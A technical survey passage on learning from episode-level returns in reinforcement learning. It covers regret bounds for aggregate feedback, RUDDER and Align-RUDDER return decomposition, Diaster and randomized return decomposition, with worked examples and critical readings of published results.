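With n copies each of AC and BD, the matrix Z has eigenvalue 2n + L along the visit counts of AC and of BD, and L in the directions orthogonal to both. The counts for AC have squared length 2 and lie entirely along a well-covered direction, so the squared width is 2/(2n + L). The counts for AD also have squared length 2, but half of that lies in a direction with no data. The squared width is therefore 1/(2n + L) + 1/L, and the second term does not depend on n.

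| Squared width for | n copies each of AC and BD | n copies of all four episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 2/(2n+L) | 1/(4n+L) + 1/(2n+L) |
| AD | 1/(2n+L) + 1/L | 1/(4n+L) + 1/(2n+L) |
| A, then stop | 1/(2(2n+L)) + 1/(2L) | 1/(4(4n+L)) + 1/(2(2n+L)) + 1/(4L) |

With L = 1 and n = 50, the width is 0.14 for AC and about 1.00 for AD. With a hundred times as much data, the width for AC falls to 0.014, while the width for AD barely changes. Having all four combinations in the data solves the problem for AD, but the squared width for stopping after A remains at least 1/(4L), because the value of stopping there depends on k.

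The full bound for AD is too loose to predict the error, which is ½. Since ℓ is at least √(LM) and the width is more than 1/√L, their product always exceeds √M, which is 2 when there are four pairs. Two steps with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot return more than 2 anyway. The bound still correctly indicates that the data provide no information about AD, which the low training loss does not show because the fit is perfect.

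### How much coverage a fixed data set needs

The AD example suggests that the data must contain every sequence of choices a new policy might make, which would be infeasible in long episodes. If the policy that collected the data takes the rarer of two actions one time in ten, a policy that always takes it is 10 times as likely to take it at any given step, but 10^H times as likely to take it at all H steps.

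Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the smaller ratio is the one that matters. Let c be the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, between how often the new policy visits a pair and how often the data-collecting policy does. They assume returns between 0 and 1 and a finite list of candidate reward functions, ℛ, that includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares model's error in the new policy's expected return is at most of the order

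$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Their proof requires the data-collecting policy to have no memory. Among episodes that pass through the same state halfway, the earlier steps are then independent of the later ones. The model's error on a whole episode is the sum of its errors on the earlier and later steps. Because the two errors are independent, if either varied between episodes, so would their sum. So if the model fits whole episodes well, its error on the earlier steps must be nearly constant, and its error on the later steps must be close to the negative of that constant. With all four combinations in the data, that constant is k.

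This argument does not apply to data with only AC and BD. The minimum-norm fit is ½ too low for A and exactly right for B, so the error on the first step does vary. The returns don't reveal this because A is always followed by C, which is ½ too high and cancels the error. If both first choices lead to the same state, a policy without memory could not keep producing such data, since it would sometimes follow A with D. If they lead to different states, D after A is a state-action pair missing from the data, and c is infinite.

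This limitation matters for return decomposition because the stored episodes usually come from a sequence of different policies. An early policy that always chose AC and a later one that always chose BD would together produce exactly the data on which the fit fails, even though neither policy has memory. The theorem assumes that all the episodes come from one policy.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how much performance is lost when the data contain only totals. Each step can earn up to 1 in their setting, so a return can be as large as H. Their algorithm falls short of the best policy by at most about H²√(c/N), apart from logarithmic factors, where c now measures only how well the data cover that best policy. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H² or the √N. Their hard case has deterministic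 transitions and two actions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rewards being summed. An agent that sees only totals may need on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. Labels on every step would reduce this by a factor of H, so in the worst case totals require about 100 times as many episodes when H is 100.

The algorithm is pessimistic. For each policy, it looks for step rewards and value estimates that fit the data reasonably well but give the policy a low score. With only AC and BD in the data, and rewards between 0 and 1, the return of 0 for BD forces B and D to be 0. A can be anything from 0 to 1, as long as A and C sum to 1. The pessimistic score is 1 for AC and 0 for AD, so the agent chooses AC, which is in the data.

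### Letting the agent fill the gaps

An agent that collects its own data can try AD. Theorists usually measure how well such an agent does by its *regret*, the sum over K episodes of the difference between the best policy's expected return and that of the policy the agent used. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

The first algorithm of Efroni and colleagues assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted return plus ℓ times the width. After 50 episodes each of AC and BD, with L = 2 and δ = 0.1, AC scores about 2.0, while AD and BC each score about 5.7. The agent therefore tries AD or BC next, and either choice narrows the width for both. The agent does not try to find k, because k does not contribute to the width of any full episode.

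The catch is that finding the policy with the highest score is computationally hard in general. Efroni and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, which adds random noise to the fitted rewards, with more noise in directions that the data cover poorly, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were real. This approach is called Thompson sampling. A third version also handles unknown transitions by adding a bonus for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely visited. With S for the number of states, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds are:

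| Method | Transitions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return plus width | known | M H √K |
| Thompson sampling | known | M^{3/2} H √K |
| Thompson sampling plus visit bonus | unknown | √S M^{3/2} H^{3/2} √K |

The last row assumes that M is at least H. All three methods fit the rewards to the actual visits rather than the policy's expected visits, so a poor estimate of the transitions does not distort the reward estimate.

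Agents that see every step reward can achieve a regret of about H√(MK), even with unknown transitions. The bound in the first row is √M times larger. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of that gap is unavoidable.

*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list. It assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, and uses the same regression with features in place of visit counts. The algorithm draws several random perturbations of the fitted rewards and follows the one with the highest estimated return. Its regret is about √(d⁵H⁷K), which does not depend on the number of states but grows quickly with H.

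An agent can also avoid estimating step rewards. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses the expected total cost of an episode given that it visits a given state and takes a given action there, which the agent can estimate by averaging whole-episode costs. For a policy without memory, the cost before reaching a state is independent of the action taken there, so these averages rank the actions in a state just as Q-values do. If the agent in the two-step task chooses at random, the average return is 1 for A, 0 for B and ½ for both C and D, which correctly shows that the second choice is irrelevant. The paper allows the costs to change from episode to episode in the worst possible way, and it proves that regret must then be at least of the order of H²√(MK).

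### One yes-or-no label per episode

Sometimes the only score is whether the episode succeeded. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot folding clothes, where it is easy to check the finished pile and hard to score each movement. In their model, the episode has d features φ(τ) with unknown weights w, and the probability of success is

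$$\mu(w\cdot\phi(\tau)),\qquad \mu(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The features can be visit counts. The weights then act as step rewards, and their sum over an episode determines the odds of success. Logistic regression replaces least squares.

The best policy in this model may need memory even when the features add up over steps. Suppose the last step offers a choice between adding nothing to the sum and a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If the sum so far is −3, gambling is better, with a success probability of 0.14 compared with 0.05 for adding nothing. If the sum is +3, adding nothing is better, with a success probability of 0.95 compared with 0.86 for gambling. The best action therefore depends on the earlier steps, even if the current state looks the same.

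Chatterji and colleagues prove that the regret of their main algorithm grows no faster than

$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)M}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+b^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt K$$

apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with K. Here b is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. The number κ measures how flat the curve μ can get, and is the largest value of 1/μ′(z) that can occur. It is 4 at z = 0, where success and failure are equally likely, and about 150 at z = 5, where nearly every episode succeeds. Labels that are almost always the same reveal little about the weights, and κ can grow exponentially with b.

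Finding the best policy with memory can take too much computation, so Chatterji and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, whose regret grows somewhat faster. It requires features that add up over steps, with the features of different steps orthogonal to each other. For every direction in feature space, some policy must also give expected features whose component in that direction is well above zero. Plain visit counts for A, B, C and D fail this condition because their component along u = (1, 1, −1, −1) is zero in every episode. Two features avoid this problem, one positive for A and negative for B, the other positive for C and negative for D. They leave out the quantity k, which the labels cannot determine.

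### Scores for segments, and scores without the path

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies the middle ground between one score per step and one per episode by dividing each episode into m equal segments and giving the agent a score for each. According to the summary in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026), the upper and lower bounds both grow as √(HK) regardless of m when the scores are segment sums, but both contain a factor of e^{H/m} when the scores are yes-or-no labels. With H = 20, that factor is about 485 million for one label per episode and about 7 for ten.

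This is because a long segment can accumulate a large total, which falls on the flat part of the logistic curve. Its label is then almost certain in advance and carries little information, whereas a sum stays informative however large it gets. Cutting the two-step task into two segments would reveal k, but k has no effect on regret, so it is less surprising that extra sums help so little. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory to large state spaces and, for yes-or-no labels, lets the agent choose where to cut the episode.

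All of these results assume that the agent knows which states it visited. The regression needs those visit counts as well as the returns. Zhuo and colleagues study the case where the agent observes only the total return. Even with two possible states at each stage and two actions, regret can then be as large as 2^{H/2}√K, where 2^{H/2} is about 1,000 for 20 steps.

### When fitting first and exploring second fails

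The loop in the first section fits a reward model and then improves the policy using that model's rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that separating these steps can fail. In the worst case, an agent that fits a single reward model by the sum-matching loss and then explores optimistically with that model's rewards keeps returning to episodes from which it learns nothing new, and never finds a good policy.

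A small change to the two-step task shows how an agent can miss the best episode. Suppose that A and D each give a reward of 1, and that the data contain only AC and BD, which both return 1. The minimum-norm fit assigns ½ to each of the four choices and so predicts a return of 1 for every episode. An agent that chooses by these predictions won't favor AD, even though it would return 2.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the rewards and the value estimates together. Their algorithm picks the pair that predicts the highest return while still fitting the data reasonably well, so it keeps testing high-return explanations that the data have not ruled out. With returns between 0 and 1, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best policy's return is about H³/ε² times a measure of how hard the task's states are to cover, times the complexity of the candidate functions.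 That is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs when it is given every step reward.

They also found tasks in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. These tasks have two steps and known transitions, and each step's reward is a nonlinear function of d features. An agent needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees both rewards, but exponentially many in d if it sees only their sum, because the problem becomes as hard as searching for one unknown direction when the score is flat almost everywhere else. This is compatible with the first result, which depends on how many different situations the agent has to cover, because that number is enormous in these tasks. Ren and Xie report a similar barrier for episodes that succeed only if every step succeeds, where the agent may need 2^H episodes. The score there is a product, which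 a sum of step rewards cannot represent.

For tasks with deterministic transitions, Chen and colleagues give a simpler method that needs no separate reward model. In these tasks, the reward for a step equals the Q-value of the action minus the value of the next state s′, both under the best policy. The method replaces r̂ with this difference in the sum-matching loss and fits the Q-values directly to the returns.

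## Crediting changes in the predicted return: RUDDER and its successors

The sum-matching loss compares only totals, so it doesn't determine which steps should receive the reward. RUDDER, the method Arjona-Medina and colleagues used to introduce return decomposition, also uses the order of events. An LSTM reads the episode one step at a time and, after each step, predicts the final return. Each step's reward is the change it causes in that prediction. If the predicted return jumps when the agent takes the key and stays level in the corridor, the step that takes the key receives the reward and the corridor steps receive none.

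### From predictions to step rewards

Write gₜ for the prediction after step t of an episode with T steps, and G for the episode's true return. The step rewards are

$$\hat r_t=g_t-g_{t-1},\qquad g_0=0$$

When these are added up, every prediction except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t=(g_1-0)+(g_2-g_1)+\dots+(g_T-g_{T-1})=g_T$$

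The step rewards sum to the last prediction, g_T, which may differ from the true return, G. RUDDER therefore adds a correction of G − g_T after the last step, so the rewards in every episode sum exactly to the true return, however bad the predictor is.

The run below uses the door that jams one time in five and an LSTM whose predictions are only approximately right. The agent takes the key, and the door opens.

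| | Takes key | Steps 2–49 | Step 50 | Step 51 | Steps 52–99 | Door opens | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction afterwards | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – |
| Reward | +0.70 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The rewards add up to 1. If the door had jammed and the last prediction had been 0.1, the reward at the last step would have been −0.6 and the correction −0.1, and the rewards would have added up to 0. The rewards at steps 50 and 51 are spurious, because nothing in the corridor changes the expected return.

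The correction covers both luck that no predictor could foresee and the predictor's mistakes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the two can't be told apart early in training. If an untrained network always predicts 0, the correction equals the whole return, and the agent faces the original task again. A perfect predictor outputs the Q-value after each step, so its differences form an optimal redistribution and the correction averages zero. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead spread the correction evenly over the episode. In the run above, each of the 100 steps would then receive an extra 0.001, which arrives earlier but is spurious for the corridor steps.

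The network also has to make its predictions early. If training scored only the last prediction, the network could output 0 until the final step and then give the right answer, which would assign the whole reward to that step. In the Atari experiments described below, the loss therefore includes the squared error of the prediction at every step, weighted a tenth as much as the error of the final prediction. Another term, with the same weight as the per-step errors, trains the network to forecast what it will predict ten steps later.

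Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three ways to divide a predicted return among the steps of an episode. One takes the differences between successive predictions. The other two, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, trace the final prediction back to the inputs. These two methods use information from later in the episode, so the reward for the same step can vary with what happened afterwards. That variation adds noise, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences.

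### How the agent uses the step rewards

Suppose a policy-gradient agent judges each action by the sum of all rewards from that step on, including the correction. These rewards add up to

$$(g_T-g_{t-1})+(G-g_T)=G-g_{t-1}$$

This is the ordinary return minus a number that was fixed before the agent chose its action. Subtracting it reduces noise, as subtracting the average return did in the first section, and errors in it do not bias the update. But luck after the action still affects the credit. Even with a perfect predictor, an agent that has the key would credit each corridor step with +0.2 if the door opened and −0.8 if it jammed.

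An agent that looks only at the immediate step reward avoids this noise, since a perfect predictor gives each corridor step exactly 0. It also loses the protection, because any prediction error directly affects its choices. RUDDER's basic algorithm for small tasks takes this riskier approach, estimating how good an action is by averaging its immediate step rewards. A less risky variant uses TD learning to estimate how much reward is still to come after each step, and moves that amount forward to that step. If the agent can foresee a reward of 10 twenty steps ahead, the variant adds 10 now and subtracts 10 when the reward arrives.

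### When later states explain the early action away

A network can predict every final return correctly without using the action that caused it. In the key task, the state includes whether the agent holds the key, so the network can get this information from the last state without remembering the first step. Its prediction may then change only at the end, and the last step gets the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem. It arises in any task with a Markov reward at the end, because the final state has to contain everything from earlier steps that affects that reward.

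To fix this, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The indicator for the key changes only once, so its difference is 1 when the agent takes the key and 0 at every other step. By the end of the corridor, nothing in the input shows whether the agent has the key. To predict the return, the LSTM has to store the event when it happens, and its prediction changes at that step.

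This argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that no later difference carries information about an earlier one. The key task violates this assumption if the final state shows the door, because the door opening is itself a difference between two states and reveals that the agent had the key. A network could then predict the return from the door alone. Scoring the predictions at every step discourages this, because such a network makes large errors all along the corridor.

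In the Atari experiments, the network received the current frame as well as the difference between consecutive frames, so it still had direct access to later states. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute RUDDER's poor result in the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

### How prediction errors become rewards

When the true expected return stays the same, any change in the prediction is an error, and RUDDER assigns that error as a step reward. A feedforward network is especially prone to this because it has no memory. It estimates the expected return afresh from each state and action, with a slightly different error each time.

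Arjona-Medina and colleagues give three reasons to expect fewer spurious rewards from an LSTM. First, it learns to store something only when there is strong evidence that the expected return has changed, and its prediction stays the same as long as it stores nothing new. Second, it can reuse what it has stored, such as the fact that the agent took the key, so its errors tend to be smaller. Third, consecutive predictions come from nearly the same memory, so their errors are similar and mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

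The third effect can be large. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ and consecutive errors have a correlation of ρ, the spurious reward at each step has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.14 per step if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.014 if their correlation is 0.99. An LSTM that predicts 0.7 throughout the corridor, when the correct value is 0.8, gives the steps within it no spurious reward.

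This is also why RUDDER can work before its predictions are accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that they first tried, without success, to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function. Returns vary so much at the start of an episode that the early predictions were poor. The last prediction is easier to learn because less of the return still depends on chance by then. Learning to make that last prediction led the network to store the key event, and its prediction then jumped at that event even though the predicted value was still wrong.

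According to the RUDDER paper, redistribution can still introduce spurious rewards that disrupt learning. The paper also reports that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and takes extra time to train, which may not be worthwhile when rewards are not delayed.

### Three tasks with long delays

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks, each meant to be hard for one kind of competing method. They measured how many episodes an agent needed to solve each task as the reward delay grew, with 100 trials per setting.

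The first, Grid World, tests TD learning. An agent can walk to a bomb and defuse it, which half the time pays a large reward at the end of the episode, or it can run away and collect small rewards immediately. RUDDER learned faster than every rival at all delays. According to the appendix, however, there were 300 runs rather than 100 trials, and RUDDER used the optimal redistribution. If so, the result shows how quickly an agent learns from ideal step rewards but does not show that an LSTM can find them.

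The second task, The Choice, tests Monte Carlo estimation, which judges an action by averaging the full returns that followed it. Only the first action matters, and one of the two options earns a bonus. The agent then drifts at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, and the number of charged states it visits shifts the final score up or down by an amount that averages zero. Monte Carlo estimation can remove this noise only by averaging over many episodes. An LSTM can learn how much each charged state adds to the score and assign that amount to the visit itself, which leaves the first action with a much cleaner reward. The average number of episodes needed was:

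| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

Q-learning here is a TD method that applies each error to many recent steps at once. RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, which is a strong result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage over Q-learning as exponential in the delay, but Q-learning's average learning time grows more slowly than that in these results. Exponential growth would multiply that time by the same factor for every ten extra steps of delay. Instead, the factor fell from 2.6 between delays of 10 and 20 to 1.8 between 20 and 30, and 1.5 between 30 and 40.

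The third task, Trace-Back, tests potential-based shaping. An agent that starts by moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end. Any other first two moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. When the delay increased from 6 steps to 20, Q-learning's learning time rose from about 14,700 episodes to 186,900, while RUDDER's stayed at roughly 1,000. The best shaping method at these delays took its potential from the LSTM's predictions, but its learning time still rose from about 4,000 episodes to 35,900. All the shaping methods kept the original late reward, so the agent still had to propagate it back to the first two moves. The comparison left out Monte Carlo estimation, which solves this task very fast according to the appendix.

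### Fifty-two Atari games

The larger test compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Both versions trained for 200 million frames with three random seeds. Both used settings that Arjona-Medina and colleagues had tuned for PPO without RUDDER.

RUDDER beat the baseline on 29 of 52 games, measured by average score over the last ten training games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues count the other 23 for the baseline, but two of those were ties, with both versions scoring 21 in Pong and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. If each of the remaining 50 games were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 21 would occur about one time in three, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general improvement.

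The case is better for games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues picked out Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, where a high score depends on learning from a delayed reward and less on immediate rewards or extensive exploration. RUDDER's final scores were much higher on all four. Some of its losses elsewhere were just as large:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
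| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also examined which actions RUDDER rewarded. In Bowling, the game gives a reward only at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after the turn starts, but RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, it rewarded entering a room with treasure and then approaching the treasure. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen. All of these actions could plausibly lead to a higher score. RUDDER failed in Hero because of spurious rewards, and in Qbert because the LSTM overfitted to the first levels.

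To guard against a bad LSTM, the agent also mixed two advantage estimates, one from the game's own rewards and one from the step rewards. The weight on the second depended on how well the LSTM had predicted the return, and it fell to zero once the error reached a fifth of its maximum. Even so, RUDDER scored less than half as much as the baseline in Hero. An LSTM that predicts the return accurately can still produce spurious step rewards, because errors in its earlier predictions cancel when the step rewards are summed.

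### What the predictor needs

A predictor can't learn from returns that never vary, so in the Atari experiments RUDDER did not train or use its LSTM until it had stored at least 32 sequences, not all with the same return. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions averaged close to zero throughout training, which left the LSTM almost nothing to learn from. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest using human demonstrations to supply the missing high-return examples. They also made two of the eight parallel players explore more widely for part of each game.

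To keep the returns varied, RUDDER stores up to 128 sequences, giving priority to those with a large prediction error or an unusual return. The correct step rewards depend on the current policy, but these sequences are not a representative sample of its behavior. In the earlier example of choosing between a skill branch and a luck branch, a predictor fitted to old episodes would still value both branches equally after the agent had learned the right final action. The total reward would be right, but the extra reward for the skill branch would arrive at the final action or in the correction rather than at the choice of branch.

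The Atari network was also trained on stretches of 512 steps rather than whole games, with PPO's value estimate standing in for any reward still to come when a stretch ended. Only that estimate could link a cause to an effect more than 512 steps later, and it comes from the kind of learning that RUDDER was meant to improve on.

### A simpler rival in the watch-repair task

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, a study from October 2026, tested RUDDER on a version of RUDDER's introductory example. An agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. Fifty steps later, it receives the sale price minus the delivery costs, which depend partly on two counters that rise at random during the episode. The study's parameters imply that repairing gains 3.5 on average for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. The counters alone give the return a standard deviation of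 about 11, so it is hard to tell from any single episode whether repairing was the right decision.

The rival method first tests which parts of the state change more often under one action than the other, and finds that only the "repaired" indicator does. It then averages the full returns for each brand and decision, rather than predicting them, and ignores the random counters. Over 20 seeds, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes before its decisions were right 95% of the time, while RUDDER needed 3,327. RUDDER's slowest run took 10,936 episodes.

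Both methods reached the target in every run, so RUDDER found the decision that mattered. Its LSTM started training only after more than 256 episodes, which explains a small part of the gap. Nineteen of the other method's 20 runs finished within 25 episodes of each other, probably because a fixed exploration schedule and a 750-episode moving average largely determined how long they lasted.

The task suits the competing method well because it has only five state variables and a single decision, so a simple statistical test can identify which variable the agent controls. No such test is available for a game with thousands of pixels. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* also includes a version for a language-model agent that replaces the statistical test with a hand-written rule, but it does not compare that version with RUDDER.

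### Aligning a handful of demonstrations

An LSTM needs many episodes, including successful ones, which an agent may never produce in a hard task. In *Align-RUDDER*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) instead assume that a few expert demonstrations are available. Training an LSTM on these is difficult because they all have high returns. The researcher has to add random episodes with low returns, which leaves no training examples with intermediate returns. Align-RUDDER replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts of a protein that related species share.

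The method has five steps:

1. It groups changes of state into a small number of event types, so that each demonstration becomes a short string of events.
2. It sets a score for matching events. Two events of the same type score 1/p, where p is the share of all events that have that type. Two different events get a fixed score, usually a small negative number.
3. It lines up the demonstrations, with gaps where necessary, so that the total score is as high as possible.
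4. It turns the alignment into a profile, which records how well each type of event fits at each position.
5. It scores a new episode against the profile after every step and pays the change in score.

Suppose the demonstrations are wKwwD, KwD and wwKwD, where K is taking the key, D is reaching the door and w is an idle move. Of the 13 events, three are K, three are D and seven are w. A match between two keys scores 13/3, or about 4.3, while a match between two idle moves scores 13/7, or about 1.9. The alignment therefore puts the keys in one column and the doors in another, and fills the spaces between them with gaps. When a new agent takes the key, its episode fits the profile better, and the rise in score becomes the reward.

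Patil and colleagues scale these rewards by a constant so that their average total over the demonstrations matches the demonstrations' average return. As in RUDDER, a correction at the end of each episode makes the rewards add up to exactly that episode's return. They point out that a poor alignment therefore cannot change which policies are best, though it may fail to speed up learning.

They compared the two predictors on a one-dimensional task with a key and a chest. After training on 2, 5 or 10 episodes, each model redistributed the returns of 1,000 new episodes. A key event counted as detected if its reward was above the average for its episode. Alignment detected 96% of the key events, and the LSTM detected 46%. The measure does not penalise rewards for irrelevant steps, so it does not show how much spurious credit alignment gives.

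In two grid worlds, one with four rooms and one with eight, an agent given at most ten demonstrations learned significantly faster with Align-RUDDER than with RUDDER's LSTM or three methods that learn from demonstrations. The hardest test was mining a diamond in Minecraft, which requires gathering materials and building a series of tools. The agent received a reward only for the diamond. Patil and colleagues used 19 event types to align the ten shortest successful human demonstrations, then divided the task into 31 sub-tasks at the points where the redistributed reward was high. A separate agent learned each sub-task, first by imitating the demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

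The complete system found a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. This rate is low, but it required an average success rate of about 80% across a chain of 31 sub-tasks. At 50% per sub-task, the whole chain would have worked about once in two billion attempts. The result does not isolate the effect of the step rewards, because the system also relied on imitation and on the division into sub-tasks.

Alignment works only if the demonstrators follow the same strategy. If they share no events, the correction assigns the whole return to the end of the episode, which doesn't help the agent. Patil and colleagues also warn against using many more than about 20 event types, because good alignments then become hard to tell from random ones. Merging types avoids this but can hide an important event by grouping it with a common one. Since the alignment includes only successful demonstrations, a habit that every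 demonstrator happens to share gets credit just as a necessary step does.

### Cutting the episode in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, keep the idea of taking differences but change what the network estimates. Their method, Diaster, cuts each stored episode after a random step c. A recurrent network f scores the part before the cut and the part after it, and training minimises

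$$\big(f(\tau_{1:c})+f(\tau_{c+1:T})-G\big)^2$$

where τ₁:c stands for the first c steps and τ_{c+1:T} for the rest. An empty part scores 0, so when the cut falls before the first step, f has to match the return of the whole episode. The reward for step t is f(τ₁:t) − f(τ₁:t−1). These differences telescope to the score of the whole episode, just as RUDDER's do.

RUDDER's network and Diaster's f estimate different quantities. Suppose a simulated robot has collected 2,000 points halfway through an episode and will finish with 4,000. RUDDER's network should already predict about 4,000, because its estimate includes expected future rewards, while f should assign about 2,000 to the first half.

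Diaster's differences depend on the whole history up to each step. A second network therefore learns to predict their average from only the current state and action, and the policy trains on this Markov reward. Lin and colleagues removed the second network in four tasks, and performance fell in all of them.

They also prove that the averaged rewards rank the actions in each state as the true rewards would, provided f matches the full returns and the averages are taken over episodes from the current policy. In practice, the averages also include stored episodes from earlier policies. The proof uses f only on complete episodes, so a function that gives 0 to every unfinished episode and the full return to every finished one would meet the proof's condition on f, even though it puts all the reward on the last step. How early the credit arrives therefore depends on what the network learns from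 the cut episodes.

In the key task, the cuts help only when the part of the episode after the cut looks the same in successes and failures. The difference in return then has to go to the first part, which shows whether the agent has the key. If both parts of a successful episode show that the agent has the key, any split fits, such as 0.3 before the cut and 0.7 after it. RUDDER's state differences are meant to prevent this by keeping later steps from repeating what earlier ones revealed.

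Lin and colleagues tested Diaster on seven simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo, with one score per episode and five seeds. RUDDER did much worse than Diaster on all seven. A likely reason is that RUDDER is designed to find a few events that each change the expected return a lot. Patil and colleagues describe its basic premise as the idea that the Q-function of a complex task is mostly flat with occasional steps. A robot that earns a little reward for every bit of forward movement has no such events, and 1,000 small changes in expected return are easily lost among prediction errors. In most tasks, Diaster also learned faster than the random-subset method of Ren and colleagues and a method that gives every step an equal share of the return, but both did slightly better than Diaster in HumanoidStandup.

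Lin and colleagues varied the number of cuts in four tasks. The best results came from one or five cuts, and neither zero cuts nor 999 gave acceptable results in any of the tasks. With no cuts, the network is trained only to match complete episodes, so the loss does not constrain how it values unfinished ones. With 999 cuts in an episode of 1,000 steps, every part is a single step and the loss becomes the ordinary sum-matching loss.

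## Fitting returns from random subsets of steps

To compute the sum-matching loss for one HalfCheetah episode, a reward model has to evaluate all 1,000 steps. *Randomized return decomposition* (RRD), which Ren and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2022, evaluates only a few randomly chosen steps of each episode. It also pulls the learned step rewards within an episode towards their average. This works well for a running robot, but it can remove nearly all the credit from a single decisive step.

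For an episode with T steps, RRD draws K different steps at random, adds up their step rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K. If 64 of 1,000 steps have rewards that add up to 200, for example, the estimated return is 3,125. The model then trains on the squared difference between this estimate and the true return:

$$\mathcal L_K(\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\,\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\Big(G-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r_t\Big)^2\Big]$$

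Here I is the set of sampled steps, and the averages are over stored episodes and random samples. For locomotion, Ren and colleagues sample K = 64 steps per episode and use 256 steps per update, so each update covers four episodes. Computing the full loss for the same four episodes would require 4,000 steps.

### The penalty for uneven rewards

The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. In the two-step task, A has a reward of 1 and every other step has a reward of 0. With K = 1 and the correct step rewards, the estimated return of AC is 2 if the sample contains A and 0 if it contains C. The true return is 1, so the squared error is 1 either way. With incorrect rewards of ½ for both A and C, the estimate would always be 1 and the squared error would be zero.

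The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Write X for the estimate and Ĝ for the sum of all T step rewards. Every step has the same chance of entering the sample, so the average of X is Ĝ. The expected squared error of a noisy estimate equals the squared error of its average plus its variance:

$$\mathbb E\big[(G-X)^2\big]=(G-\hat G)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The first term is the ordinary sum-matching loss for the episode. For the second, let v be the variance of the step rewards within the episode. The deviations from the episode's average add up to zero, so if one sampled step is above average, the others are slightly more likely to be below it. Any two sampled steps therefore have a covariance of −v/(T−1), and the average of K sampled steps has variance

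$$\frac{1}{K^2}\Big[Kv-\frac{K(K-1)\,v}{T-1}\Big]=\frac{v}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

X is T times that average, so its variance is T² times as large. Averaging over episodes gives Theorem 1 of Ren and colleagues:

$$\mathcal L_K(\hat r)=\mathcal L_{\text{full}}(\hat r)+\mathbb E_\tau\Big[T^2\,v\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

where the full loss is the sum-matching loss averaged over episodes. The second term penalises a model for giving different rewards to different steps of the same episode. When K = T, the factor in brackets is zero and only the full loss remains. As K falls, the penalty grows, and it is largest at K = 1.

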